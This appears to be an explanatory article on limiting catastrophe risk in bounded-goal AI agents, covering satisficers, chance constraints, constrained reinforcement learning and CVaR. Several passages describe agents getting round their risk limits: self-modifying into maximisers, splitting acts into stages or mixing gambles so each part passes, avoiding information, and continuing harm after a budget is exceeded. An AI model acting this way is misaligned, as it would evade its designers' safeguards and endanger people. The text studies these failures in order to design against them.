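# Limits on catastrophe probability and tail loss for AI agents with bounded goals

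## Why an agent with a modest goal may accept a small chance of catastrophe

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as working software or a stable power grid. Its builders usually express the result as a numerical score and have the agent make that score as high as it can. A *bounded-goal agent* has a goal it can fully meet, such as a set level of expected performance, and gains nothing by going further. AI safety researchers have discussed such agents for more than a decade, mainly as an alternative to agents that would do anything for a slightly better score.

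A goal that only sets a target for how well a plan does on average does not restrict how the plan can fail. If two plans both reach the target but one carries a small chance of disaster, the agent has no reason to choose the safer one. Some designers therefore propose adding a *guard*, an explicit limit on catastrophic risk, to the agent's goal.

### Plans, utilities and two kinds of agent

A *plan* is a course of action open to the agent. The corresponding term in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical feedback on its own behaviour, is *policy*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states of the world to probabilities of actions. A policy is therefore a plan that covers every situation that may come up.

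To compare plans, the agent needs a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how desirable that outcome is. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of these utilities, each weighted by the probability that the plan leads to that outcome. A plan with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth nothing has an expected utility of 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the theory behind expected utility.

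A *maximiser* takes the plan with the highest expected utility. An *expected-utility satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and has no preference among the plans that do. The word "satisfice" comes from Herbert Simon, who observed that people mostly settle for an answer that is good enough.

Researchers have formalised the idea in slightly different ways. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard rule as exploring until some action proves to be worth more than the aspiration level, then staying with that action. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) deals with repeated choices among options whose payoffs the agent has to learn. Its satisficer wants an option with an expected reward above a threshold, and a second setting fixes how confident it must be that it has found one. *Aspiration-based agents* aim for a chosen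 range of expected results, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) treats a satisficer as the special case where the range has a minimum but no maximum. All of these approaches set a condition on an average, which can be met even when some possible outcomes are very bad.

### Why anyone would want a modest goal

Maximisers are a worry because nobody can write down human preferences exactly, so the agent gets an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises virtually any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. In the paper's example, a humanoid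 robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to get it.

Catastrophe here means something much worse than a disappointing result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. This is worse than having no robot, but hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. The paper proposes measuring how far the outcome falls from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences. In practice, such a fall means undoing the benefits of past human activity.

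Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields valuable results. Designers who give an agent a bounded goal seek a similar result by limiting what it tries to achieve, without reducing its capability. The theorems do not cover this approach, so they give a reason to build satisficers but do not prove that satisficers are safe.

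The simplest way to make a goal modest is to cap it, but a cap doesn't make the agent stop once it has apparently reached the goal. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it still does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital's AI alignment wiki, makes the same point with the goal of painting a car pink. Utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars add no value, but a plan with a 0.9999 probability of a pink car still ranks above a plan with 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars raises the probability a little further, a maximiser does that.

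So the limit has to apply to expected utility, which includes the probability. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets this target once it assigns a 90% probability to having built ten. It then doesn't need to build more or keep counting the ones it has.

### Three plans

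Suppose an agent has one task and three plans for it. Success has a utility of 1 and any other outcome has a utility of 0, so a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. The threshold is 0.90.

| Plan | Success | Harmless failure | Catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |

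All three plans pass. A maximiser picks B, which has the highest expected utility, and so causes a catastrophe about once in a hundred runs. Plan B's chance of success is two percentage points higher than C's, but its chance of catastrophe is a hundred times higher. The maximiser would still pick B if it raised the chance of success by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

The satisficer is indifferent among the three plans. If it chooses uniformly at random, the probability of catastrophe is (0 + 0.01 + 0.0001) / 3, or about 0.0034, which is roughly one run in 300. That is about a third of the maximiser's risk, but the reduction depends on which plans are available, because nothing in the goal favours A or C over B. Raising the threshold to 0.94 rules out plan A and increases the risk to about 0.005. At 0.96 only B remains, and the risk is 0.01. If the threshold stays at 0.90 but seven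 more plans just like B are added, the risk is 0.008. An agent that instead stops at the first adequate plan it finds takes on that plan's risk, whatever it is.

An ordinary failure already scores 0, the lowest possible utility, so a catastrophe is no worse for the agent than a harmless failure. Plan A loses 0.08 of expected utility to failures that hurt nobody. Plan B loses only 0.03, a third of it to catastrophes, so it has the higher expected utility. A satisficer doesn't even make this comparison among plans above its threshold, because it treats them all as equally good.

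The threshold does give some protection. A plan that succeeds at least 90% of the time can cause a catastrophe at most 10% of the time, and in general a threshold of *t* on this scale limits the probability of catastrophe to 1 − *t*. But a 10% chance of catastrophe is still high. To lower the limit to one in 10,000 through the threshold alone, the designer would have to require a success probability of at least 0.9999. None of the three plans meets that requirement, and such a strict threshold brings back the pressure towards extreme measures that a modest goal is supposed to relieve.

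On a scale with no upper end, the satisficer loses even this protection. One commenter under Armstrong's post considered a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected yield is ten paperclips, so it meets a target of 9, although it will almost certainly produce none. A maximiser with a capped utility would turn this gamble down, so the two designs fail in different cases. Another exchange in the thread was about whether a satisficer would choose 20 paperclips for certain over a 90% chance of an astronomical number. The reply was that both options are above the threshold, so the agent is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker. The definition of a satisficer does not include one. The uniform draw in the example above is also a tie-breaker, and a fairly arbitrary one.

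### Extreme plans also pass

Arbital's article contains an early statement of the problem. Its satisficer may carry out any policy that produces an expected utility of at least 0.95 on the pink-car scale. This rule permits mild behaviour but does not exclude extreme solutions, because a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of a pink car also meets the threshold. The article adds that a satisficer able to modify itself could probably meet its threshold by replacing itself with a maximiser. A program can also maximise in smaller ways, since at many steps it is just as easy to take the highest-ranking option as to take a random good one. In the three-plan example, a satisficer that hands the decision to a maximiser gets plan B, which meets its goal but raises its risk from 0.0034 to 0.01.

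Armstrong draws the stronger conclusion that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless very well-programmed rules stop them from turning themselves into maximisers. Armstrong's reason is that a maximiser of some utility always gets at least as much of it, in expectation, as a satisficer of the same utility. So when the task is complicated and self-modification is simple, the easy way for a satisficer to reach its target is to become a maximiser.

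The commenter BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, enters a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and have an expected total of exactly 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

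Some other commenters were not persuaded, and one reply seems right. If Sally evaluates whole strategies instead of single moves, she can adopt the strategy "refuse the first offer" and stay as she is. Likewise, an agent that chooses among complete plans, like the one in the three-plan example, can become a maximiser but doesn't have to. That possibility is enough to support Arbital's more modest claim that the threshold fails to exclude the extreme options.

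### Pricing the harm or limiting it

An obvious fix is to extend the utility scale downwards and give catastrophe a value of −*L*. Plan B's expected utility becomes 0.97 − 0.01*L*, which drops below 0.90 once *L* exceeds 7. Plan C's becomes 0.95 − 0.0001*L*, which stays above 0.90 until *L* exceeds 500. Any penalty between 7 and 500 therefore rules out B but still allows C. But the designer has to choose *L* before knowing what plans the agent will come up with, and a penalty large enough for one set of plans may be far too small for another.

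An agent weighs a penalty for harm against the other rewards it expects, so the penalty does not rule the harm out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty is on the wrong scale, or if its value estimates are wrong in unfamiliar situations.

The usual alternative in reinforcement learning is to keep the harm in a separate account. A *Markov decision process* is a model of step-by-step choice: at each step the agent observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, adds a cost to each step and a limit on the expected total cost. For a task of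 fixed length, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *R* is the total reward over a run, *C* is the total cost and *d* is the limit on expected cost. A *constrained reinforcement learner* is an agent that learns by looking for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most *d*.

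Let the cost be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe, and set the limit *d* at 0.001. This rules out plan B, whatever its reward. The learner chooses C, which has the higher reward of the two remaining plans. It does not prefer A for having no risk, because within the limit it is as indifferent to cost as the satisficer is to extra utility. If *d* were 0.01, it would choose B again.

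The effect of a limit on expected cost also depends on what the cost measures. If it measures damage, a plan that always does one unit of damage has the same expected cost as a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing 1,000 units, so the limit allows both or neither. The average hides the rare disaster, as it did with utility. Designers can replace expected cost with a measure that responds to the tail of the distribution, an option that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions alongside the standard formula.

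Two kinds of constraint address rare disasters directly. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a specified bad event to at most δ over a stated period. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%.

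## Limiting the probability of catastrophe

For an agent that follows policy π, a chance constraint has the form

$$\Pr_{\pi}(E \text{ happens during } T)\ \le\ \delta$$

The designer has to specify the event *E* that counts as a catastrophe, the period *T*, and the highest probability δ of *E* during *T* that they will accept. The period might be one action, one task or the agent's whole time in service. Without it, a risk of "at most 0.001" could mean up to one disaster in a thousand tasks or up to one in a thousand years.

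The event can also be a total that grows over time. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give each step a cost between 0 and 1 and require the total to stay within a budget *d* with high probability:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here *c* is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. The factor γ is below 1, so later costs count for less and the total stays finite even if the run never ends. The event is the total exceeding *d*, and the period is the whole run.

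Some chance constraints have no time period. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses one while fine-tuning a language model, that is, training it further on a new task. The probability it limits is the share of prompts in a safety dataset for which the model becomes less likely, by more than a set margin, to give the desired safe answer. In the main experiments, the limit is 5%. This controls how much fine-tuning damages the model's behaviour on those prompts, but does not by itself limit how often the model causes harm in a month of use.

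### Origins in heating-oil planning

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced chance constraints as a way to plan over time under uncertainty. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the method grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be.

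The planners first modelled the problem as a game against nature, in which the company prepares for the worst weather a hostile opponent could choose, but this seemed the wrong way to think about weather. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but demand in some winters could exceed its resources, and had already done so several times. So the planners looked for a way to state a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

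The designer of an AI agent faces a similar choice. With δ = 0, the guard forbids every plan with any chance of catastrophe, which for many useful tasks may be every plan. A positive δ allows plans with a small enough chance of catastrophe, so the agent can still attempt these tasks.

In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) studied planners who maximise the probability of a result rather than its expected value, and used this model to examine Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing.

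### The three plans again

If the period is one run of the task and δ = 0.001, then of the three plans from the previous section, A and C pass. The guard rules out plan B because its risk is ten times the limit.

A satisficer that picks at random from the remaining two plans has a risk of 0.00005, or one run in 20,000, compared with about one in 300 without the guard. Adding more plans like B no longer changes the risk, because none of them pass the guard. The risk still depends on δ, since any value below 0.0001 leaves only plan A.

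### Average harm and the frequency of severe harm

Many constrained reinforcement learners have a limit on expected cost, which is a different requirement. *Markov's inequality* gives the relation between the two. Let *C* be the harm done in a run, which is never negative, and let τ be the level at which harm becomes severe. Consider a quantity that equals τ when the harm is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. *C* is never smaller than this quantity, so its average can't be smaller either:

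$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \ge\ \tau\,\Pr(C\ge\tau)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Pr(C\ge\tau)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\tau}$$

If the designer limits expected harm to 1 unit, harm of 1,000 units or more can happen in at most one run in 1,000, but harm of 10 units or more can happen in as many as one run in ten. Plans can reach these bounds. For example, a plan that does 10 units of harm in a tenth of runs and none in the rest has an average of exactly 1. Entesari and Fazlyab use the same construction to prove their version of the point. They put all the harm into a small share of cases, so the average stays low while the share of severe cases stays well above zero.

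A designer could try to replace a chance constraint with a tighter limit on average harm. To guarantee that harm of 1,000 units has a probability of at most 0.001, the average must be at most 1 unit. But this limit also excludes a plan that does exactly 2 units of harm in every run, which the chance constraint would allow.

The two limits are identical if the cost is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the probability of catastrophe. The constrained learner in the previous section had this cost and a limit of 0.001, so it was already under a chance constraint. The choice between the limits matters when the cost can take more than two values.

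### How the period changes the risk

A small risk adds up if the agent takes it often enough. If each of *n* independent steps has a probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

An agent can keep the probability of catastrophe within a limit of 0.001 at every step and still be more likely than not to cause one before it finishes. If the probability is 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

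To keep the probability of catastrophe over the whole run within 0.001, the designer can divide that limit among the steps, allowing one in a million for each. This works even if the steps are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But risk also adds up across tasks. If the agent does a million tasks, each with a risk of one in a million, the probability of at least one catastrophe is again 63%.

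Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual chance constraints, which apply to each requirement separately (such as a limit per step), from joint ones, which apply to all requirements together (such as a limit on the whole run). For catastrophes, people nearly always care about the joint limit.

An equal split is also wasteful, since some steps need more risk than others. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, describe a more flexible scheme in which the agent carries a risk threshold from step to step. It may take an action only if the risk of the current step, combined with the thresholds it passes on to the possible next states, stays within its current threshold. When the risk is a probability of catastrophe, combining the later thresholds means averaging them. Suppose the agent starts with a threshold of 0.001 and takes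 no risk at the first step. If there is a 90% chance of calm conditions, in which it can work with no risk, it can reserve a threshold of 0.01 for the remaining 10%, because the average is still 0.001.

Copies of an agent raise the same issue. A thousand copies, each with an independent 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If they instead share a flaw that makes either all of them fail or none, the chance of any catastrophe stays at 0.1%, but a failure causes a thousand catastrophes at once. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases. A fleet-wide limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe, set between 0.1% and 63%, would reject the independent copies and accept the ones that fail together.

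### Severity, and what happens after the limit is passed

A chance constraint limits the probability of a catastrophe but not its severity. If a catastrophe is defined as damage above 1,000 units and its probability can be at most 0.001, the constraint allows a plan with a 0.0005 chance of 1,001 units of damage and also a plan with a 0.0005 chance of a billion.

The constraint also gives no protection within a run once the damage has exceeded the budget. In the method that Lu and Yi propose, the agent tracks how much of the budget *d* remains, and once the budget is exceeded, the run counts as a violation whatever happens next. If the budget is 1,000 units and the agent has already done 1,001 units of damage, the probability of a violation in that run is 1 whether the agent stops or does another million units of damage. If continuing brings more reward, a reward-maximising agent with no other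 restriction will continue.

This mattered less for heating oil, because others took extraordinary measures to relieve the shortage when the company could not meet demand. The planners could therefore leave exceptional winters out of the plan. A guard against catastrophe, however, must deal with cases that perhaps nobody can fix. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares the method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also chooses how to respond after the uncertainty resolves and counts the cost of that response. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". That criticism seems fair for problems in which the size of a shortfall matters.

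A designer can recover some sensitivity to severity by using several constraints. Lu and Yi's definition allows any number, each with its own cost, budget and δ. For example, a designer might allow damage above 1,000 units with probability at most 0.001 and damage above a million with probability at most 0.00001. Sensitivity then increases only in steps, and the constraints don't distinguish between outcomes above the highest threshold. A limit on the average loss in the worst cases responds to severity throughout the tail. The designer can also add a separate rule for an agent that has already passed the limit, for instance that it must stop.

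The objection matters little if *E* is something like human extinction, because few outcomes are worse, but it matters much more if *E* is "damage above 1,000 units", since nearly all the important harm may be above that threshold.

### Treating small risks as zero

A chance constraint allows any risk below δ, so it treats plan C's one-in-10,000 risk the same as plan A's zero risk. Philosophers have debated whether it is ever reasonable to ignore small probabilities, and several of the objections to doing so apply to chance constraints.

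The case for ignoring very small probabilities is that a remote possibility can otherwise determine a decision. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe the stranger, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of several billion deaths amounts to several expected deaths, so an expected utility maximiser hands over the wallet. A *de minimis* rule avoids this by removing every outcome whose probability is below a threshold and calculating expected utility from the rest.

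*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 on similar grounds, and Bradley Monton suggests one in two quadrillion. Kosonen argues that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and only those, since probabilities just above and just below it hardly differ. Smith replies that the theory need not fix a threshold and can treat it as another input that reflects people's preferences. That reply works better for a guard than for a theory of rationality, because a designer picks δ as an engineer picks a safety margin, and a somewhat arbitrary choice can still be useful.

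Smith thinks a more serious problem is how to divide up the outcomes. Suppose one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and you may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 15,000. You want to drill into a wall. The chance of releasing blue asbestos is one in 20,000, and the chance for brown is the same, so you may ignore both and drill. But if you describe the outcome as releasing asbestos of either kind, its probability is one in 10,000 and you have to consider it. Describing the outcomes in as much detail as possible doesn't help, because with enough detail every outcome, including the harmless ones, falls below the threshold and is left out of the calculation.

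A chance constraint partly avoids this problem, because the designer names the event in advance. If the event is "the agent releases asbestos", both colours count towards it. The problem returns if the designer writes a separate constraint for each kind of harm or each possible victim. In a case that Kosonen discusses, someone fires a gun into the air in a crowded area to celebrate. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody. A constraint would forbid the shot if it limited the risk that anyone gets hurt, but not if it limited only the risk to each person.

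An agent can also divide one act into many. If it splits plan B into 100 stages, each with a catastrophe risk of 0.0001, and applies a limit of 0.001 to each stage separately, every stage passes, but the total risk is still about 0.01. Applying the limit to the total risk over a fixed period, such as a calendar year or the whole deployment, prevents this because the period doesn't depend on how the agent divides its work.

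With many agents, the same remedy requires a shared limit. Kosonen describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Kosonen considers the reply that agents should ask whether the group has a real chance of making a difference. What one agent ought to do would then depend on the choices of other agents, even distant ones it cannot affect. This is odd as a principle of rational choice, but much less odd as a rule for a fleet of AI agents, because the risk each copy may take ought to depend on how many copies are running.

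A chance constraint has two further advantages over a de minimis rule. A de minimis rule deletes unlikely outcomes from the calculation, whereas a chance constraint leaves the agent's utilities alone, so the designer can still give catastrophe a low utility and have the agent weigh risks below δ. A chance constraint can also still be a good safety rule even if it fails as a complete account of rational choice.

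Some philosophical cases still count against a chance constraint. Smith describes a lottery in which an innocent person dies if someone draws the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the risk falls below any threshold, yet the lottery seems wrong in a way that a short drive with the same risk of a fatal accident does not. Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal an outcome would be. A fatal accident on a short drive requires something to go badly wrong, while drawing the marked ticket is as normal as drawing any other. A chance constraint does not account for this difference, so it would allow a plan that deliberately includes such a lottery.

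Choosing between plans at random also causes problems because, as Kosonen points out, mixing gambles can push any probability below a threshold. Suppose the agent takes plan B, which has a 1% risk of catastrophe, with probability 0.09, and otherwise takes plan C, which has a 0.01% risk. The overall risk is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.91 × 0.0001, or about 0.00099, so the mixture meets the limit of 0.001 even though B alone does not. The agent still carries out B in 9% of cases. This leaves open whether it should check the limit again once it knows the result of the draw.

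### When information makes things worse

Free information normally can't harm a decision-maker, who can always ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a chance constraint appears to break this rule. In the example, sample information has a negative value, and perfect information is worth even less.

A simple example reproduces the effect. An agent can go ahead with a project, which is worth 1, or leave it, which is worth 0. With probability 0.05, the world is in a bad state, in which going ahead causes a catastrophe. The value of 1 does not include the harm, because the designer relies on a guard with δ = 0.05 to address it. Before acting, the agent can find out the state of the world without losing any value.

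| What the agent does | Value | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without looking | 1 | 0.05 |
| Looks, then reapplies the limit | 0.95 | 0 |
| Looks, having applied the limit only beforehand | 1 | 0.05 |

If the agent doesn't look, it faces a risk of exactly 0.05 and may go ahead. If it looks and then reapplies the limit, the bad state has a known probability of either 0 or 1. The agent must abandon the project in the bad state, which removes the whole risk but lowers its expected value to 0.95. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore prefers not to look, and would even give up as much as 0.05 of expected value to avoid finding out.

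An imperfect test gives Blau's ordering. Suppose a test detects the bad state 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. The test raises an alarm in 3% of cases, and the agent must then stop. If there is no alarm, the risk is about 2%, so the agent may go ahead. The agent's expected value with the test is 0.97, so the test is worth −0.03, compared with −0.05 for perfect information.

The agent can avoid this loss by applying the limit only once, before the inspection. The policy "go ahead whatever the inspection shows" then has a 0.05 risk of catastrophe, which is within the limit. But in the bad state, the agent now goes ahead knowing that disaster will follow. Charnes and colleagues had already drawn the corresponding distinction between constraints on total probability, which average over everything the planner might learn, and constraints on conditional probability, which must hold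 given what the planner has learned.

Operations researchers argued over Blau's example for more than a decade. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* separates its two puzzles: perfect information and sample information both have negative value, and perfect information is worth less than a sample. Jagannathan later replaced the constraint with a utility function, and neither puzzle arose. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming”* objected that the new problem is not equivalent to the original, so this result does not refute Blau. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, reviewed this exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

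*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), a paper on decisions without exact probabilities, gives a condition that helps explain the result. Free information cannot have negative value as long as the agent may still choose policies that ignore it. Reapplying the limit removes such a policy, because the agent can no longer go ahead after bad news.

Another reply is that the agent's description of its situation is incomplete. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* that adding a probability constraint can make a planner abandon its original plan when it plans again later. This happens because the constraint depends on the probabilities of all the states the system might have reached, while the planner considers only the one it did reach. If its description of the situation includes enough information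 about those probabilities, the original plan remains optimal. Chow and Pavone's thresholds serve a similar purpose. In the example, the agent can assign a threshold of 0 to the good state and 1 to the bad state, which average to 0.05 when weighted by the states' probabilities. The agent is then consistent, but it goes ahead in the bad state even though it knows this will lead to disaster.

To guard against catastrophe, it therefore seems better to reapply the limit after new information and deal with the agent's reluctance to look in some other way. The designer can make the inspection a compulsory part of the task, or include the harm in the utility by subtracting *L* if a catastrophe happens. With that subtraction, going ahead without looking is worth 1 − 0.05*L* and looking first is still worth 0.95, so looking is better whenever *L* is greater than 1. This changes the problem, which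 was the objection in the reply to Jagannathan, but a designer is free to do that.

A bounded goal also weakens the incentive to stay ignorant. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.90 accepts both the blind plan, worth 1, and the plan to inspect first, worth 0.95, so it has no reason to prefer either.

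## Limiting the average loss in the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often a catastrophe happens, whatever its severity. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for both frequency and severity. To set one, the designer first gives each outcome a *loss*, a number for how bad it is. Suppose that success has a loss of 0, a harmless failure 1 and a catastrophe 1,000.

### Two measures of the tail

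Both measures in this section use a confidence level α, such as 0.99. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss *Z* stays within with probability at least α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min\{z:\Pr(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}$$

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases. With α = 0.99, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of all possible runs.

Both come from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted investors to choose portfolios by CVaR instead of the more popular VaR. They show that when losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures generally lead to the same portfolio. The three plans from the earlier sections have a very different distribution of losses, and there the choice matters a great deal:

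| Plan | VaR | CVaR | CVaR if a catastrophe costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C | 1 | 10.99 | about 10,001 |

VaR does not separate the plans at all. Plan B's loss is at most 1 in exactly 99% of runs, so its VaR is 1, and the catastrophes in the other 1% have no effect on it. Those catastrophes are precisely B's worst 1%, so its CVaR is 1,000. Plan C's worst 1% consists of catastrophes in 0.01% of runs and harmless failures in another 0.99%:

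$$\frac{0.0001\times 1000+0.0099\times 1}{0.01}=10.99$$

If the loss from a catastrophe rises to a million, C's CVaR rises about 900-fold. Its probability of catastrophe is still 0.0001, so whether C satisfies a chance constraint does not change.

Plan C also shows why the definition needs care. Harmless failures make up 4.99% of its runs, so the worst 1% can include only some of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the definition to cases like this. Two simpler definitions give the wrong answer for plan C. The average of all losses at or above VaR is about 3, because it includes every harmless failure, while the average of losses strictly above VaR is 1,000, because it leaves them all out.

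All three definitions agree for continuous losses, and papers on reinforcement learning sometimes give one of the simpler ones. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) define CVaR as the average loss at or above a cut-off, but calculate it with a second formula that also works for plan C. They use α for the tail share in the first formula and for the confidence level in the second.

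### Calculating it with one formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is that CVaR is the solution of a small minimisation problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-t,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

Here *t* is a trial cut-off between ordinary losses and the tail. The term max(*Z* − *t*, 0) is the amount by which a loss exceeds the cut-off, or zero if the loss is below it. The expectation averages this excess over all runs. The tail contains only a 1 − α share of the runs, so dividing by 1 − α converts the result into an average over the tail. Adding *t* restores the amount subtracted from each tail loss.

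Minimizing over *t* gives the right cut-off. For plan C, the lowest value is 10.99, at *t* = 1, which is also the plan's VaR. Setting *t* = 0 gives 14.99, which is too high because the excess then includes harmless failures outside the worst 1%. Setting *t* = 10 gives 19.9, which is too high because the formula adds 10 for the whole tail, although most of the tail consists of losses of 1.

For plan B, every *t* from 1 to 1,000 gives the same result, and VaR is the lowest of these values, 1. Raising the confidence level α slightly makes B's VaR jump to 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR has no such jumps. This is useful in a guard because nobody has a strong reason to set α at 0.99 rather than 0.991.

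The formula also makes a limit easier to check. A plan's CVaR is at most *d* if the expression in braces is at most *d* for at least one value of *t*. The designer can therefore search for a plan and a cut-off together, without calculating VaR first.

### Stricter than a chance constraint

Requiring that the loss exceed some level ℓ with probability at most 1 − α is the same as requiring that VaR be at most ℓ. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so keeping CVaR at or below ℓ also satisfies this chance constraint, as Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) point out in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*.

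Markov's inequality, from the previous section, gives another way to see this. Take a cut-off *t* below ℓ. Any run with a loss above ℓ has an excess over *t* of more than ℓ − *t*, so

$$\Pr(Z>\ell)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-t,\,0)]}{\ell-t}$$

If CVaR is at most ℓ, then at the best cut-off the average excess is at most (1 − α)(ℓ − *t*), and the right-hand side is at most 1 − α. (If the best cut-off is ℓ itself, the average excess is zero and the loss never exceeds ℓ.)

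But a plan can meet the chance constraint and still have a CVaR above ℓ. With ℓ = 10 and α = 0.99, all three plans meet the chance constraint, since none of them loses more than 10 in over 1% of runs, but only plan A has a CVaR of at most 10. Plan C fails even though its probability of catastrophe is a hundredth of the 1% that the chance constraint allows. This strictness is unnecessary if the designer cares only about how often the loss exceeds 10, but it is the reason to use CVaR if a loss of 1,000 is much worse than a loss of 11.

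Nemirovski and Shapiro also show that CVaR is the least cautious of a family of substitutes for a chance constraint. A chance constraint limits the average of a score that is 1 if a run's loss is above ℓ and 0 otherwise. They replace this step function with a convex, nondecreasing curve that is never below it, so the average score can only overstate the probability of a loss above ℓ. The curve that overstates it least is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line, and this curve gives the CVaR limit.

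A CVaR limit also rejects fewer acceptable plans than a limit on the average. The previous section's plan that does exactly 2 units of harm in every run failed the limit on average harm, but its CVaR at α = 0.999 is 2, so it passes a CVaR limit of 1,000. Setting *t* = 0 in the formula shows that, when losses are never negative, any plan that meets the limit on the average also meets the CVaR limit.

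Operations researchers had another reason to accept the extra caution. The plans that satisfy a chance constraint can form a non-convex set, in which a search may get stuck at a poor solution, whereas a CVaR limit gives a convex set whenever the loss is a convex function of the decision. Convexity helps with portfolios and power networks but much less with agents run by neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the network's parameters.

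### Coherence, and losses that add up

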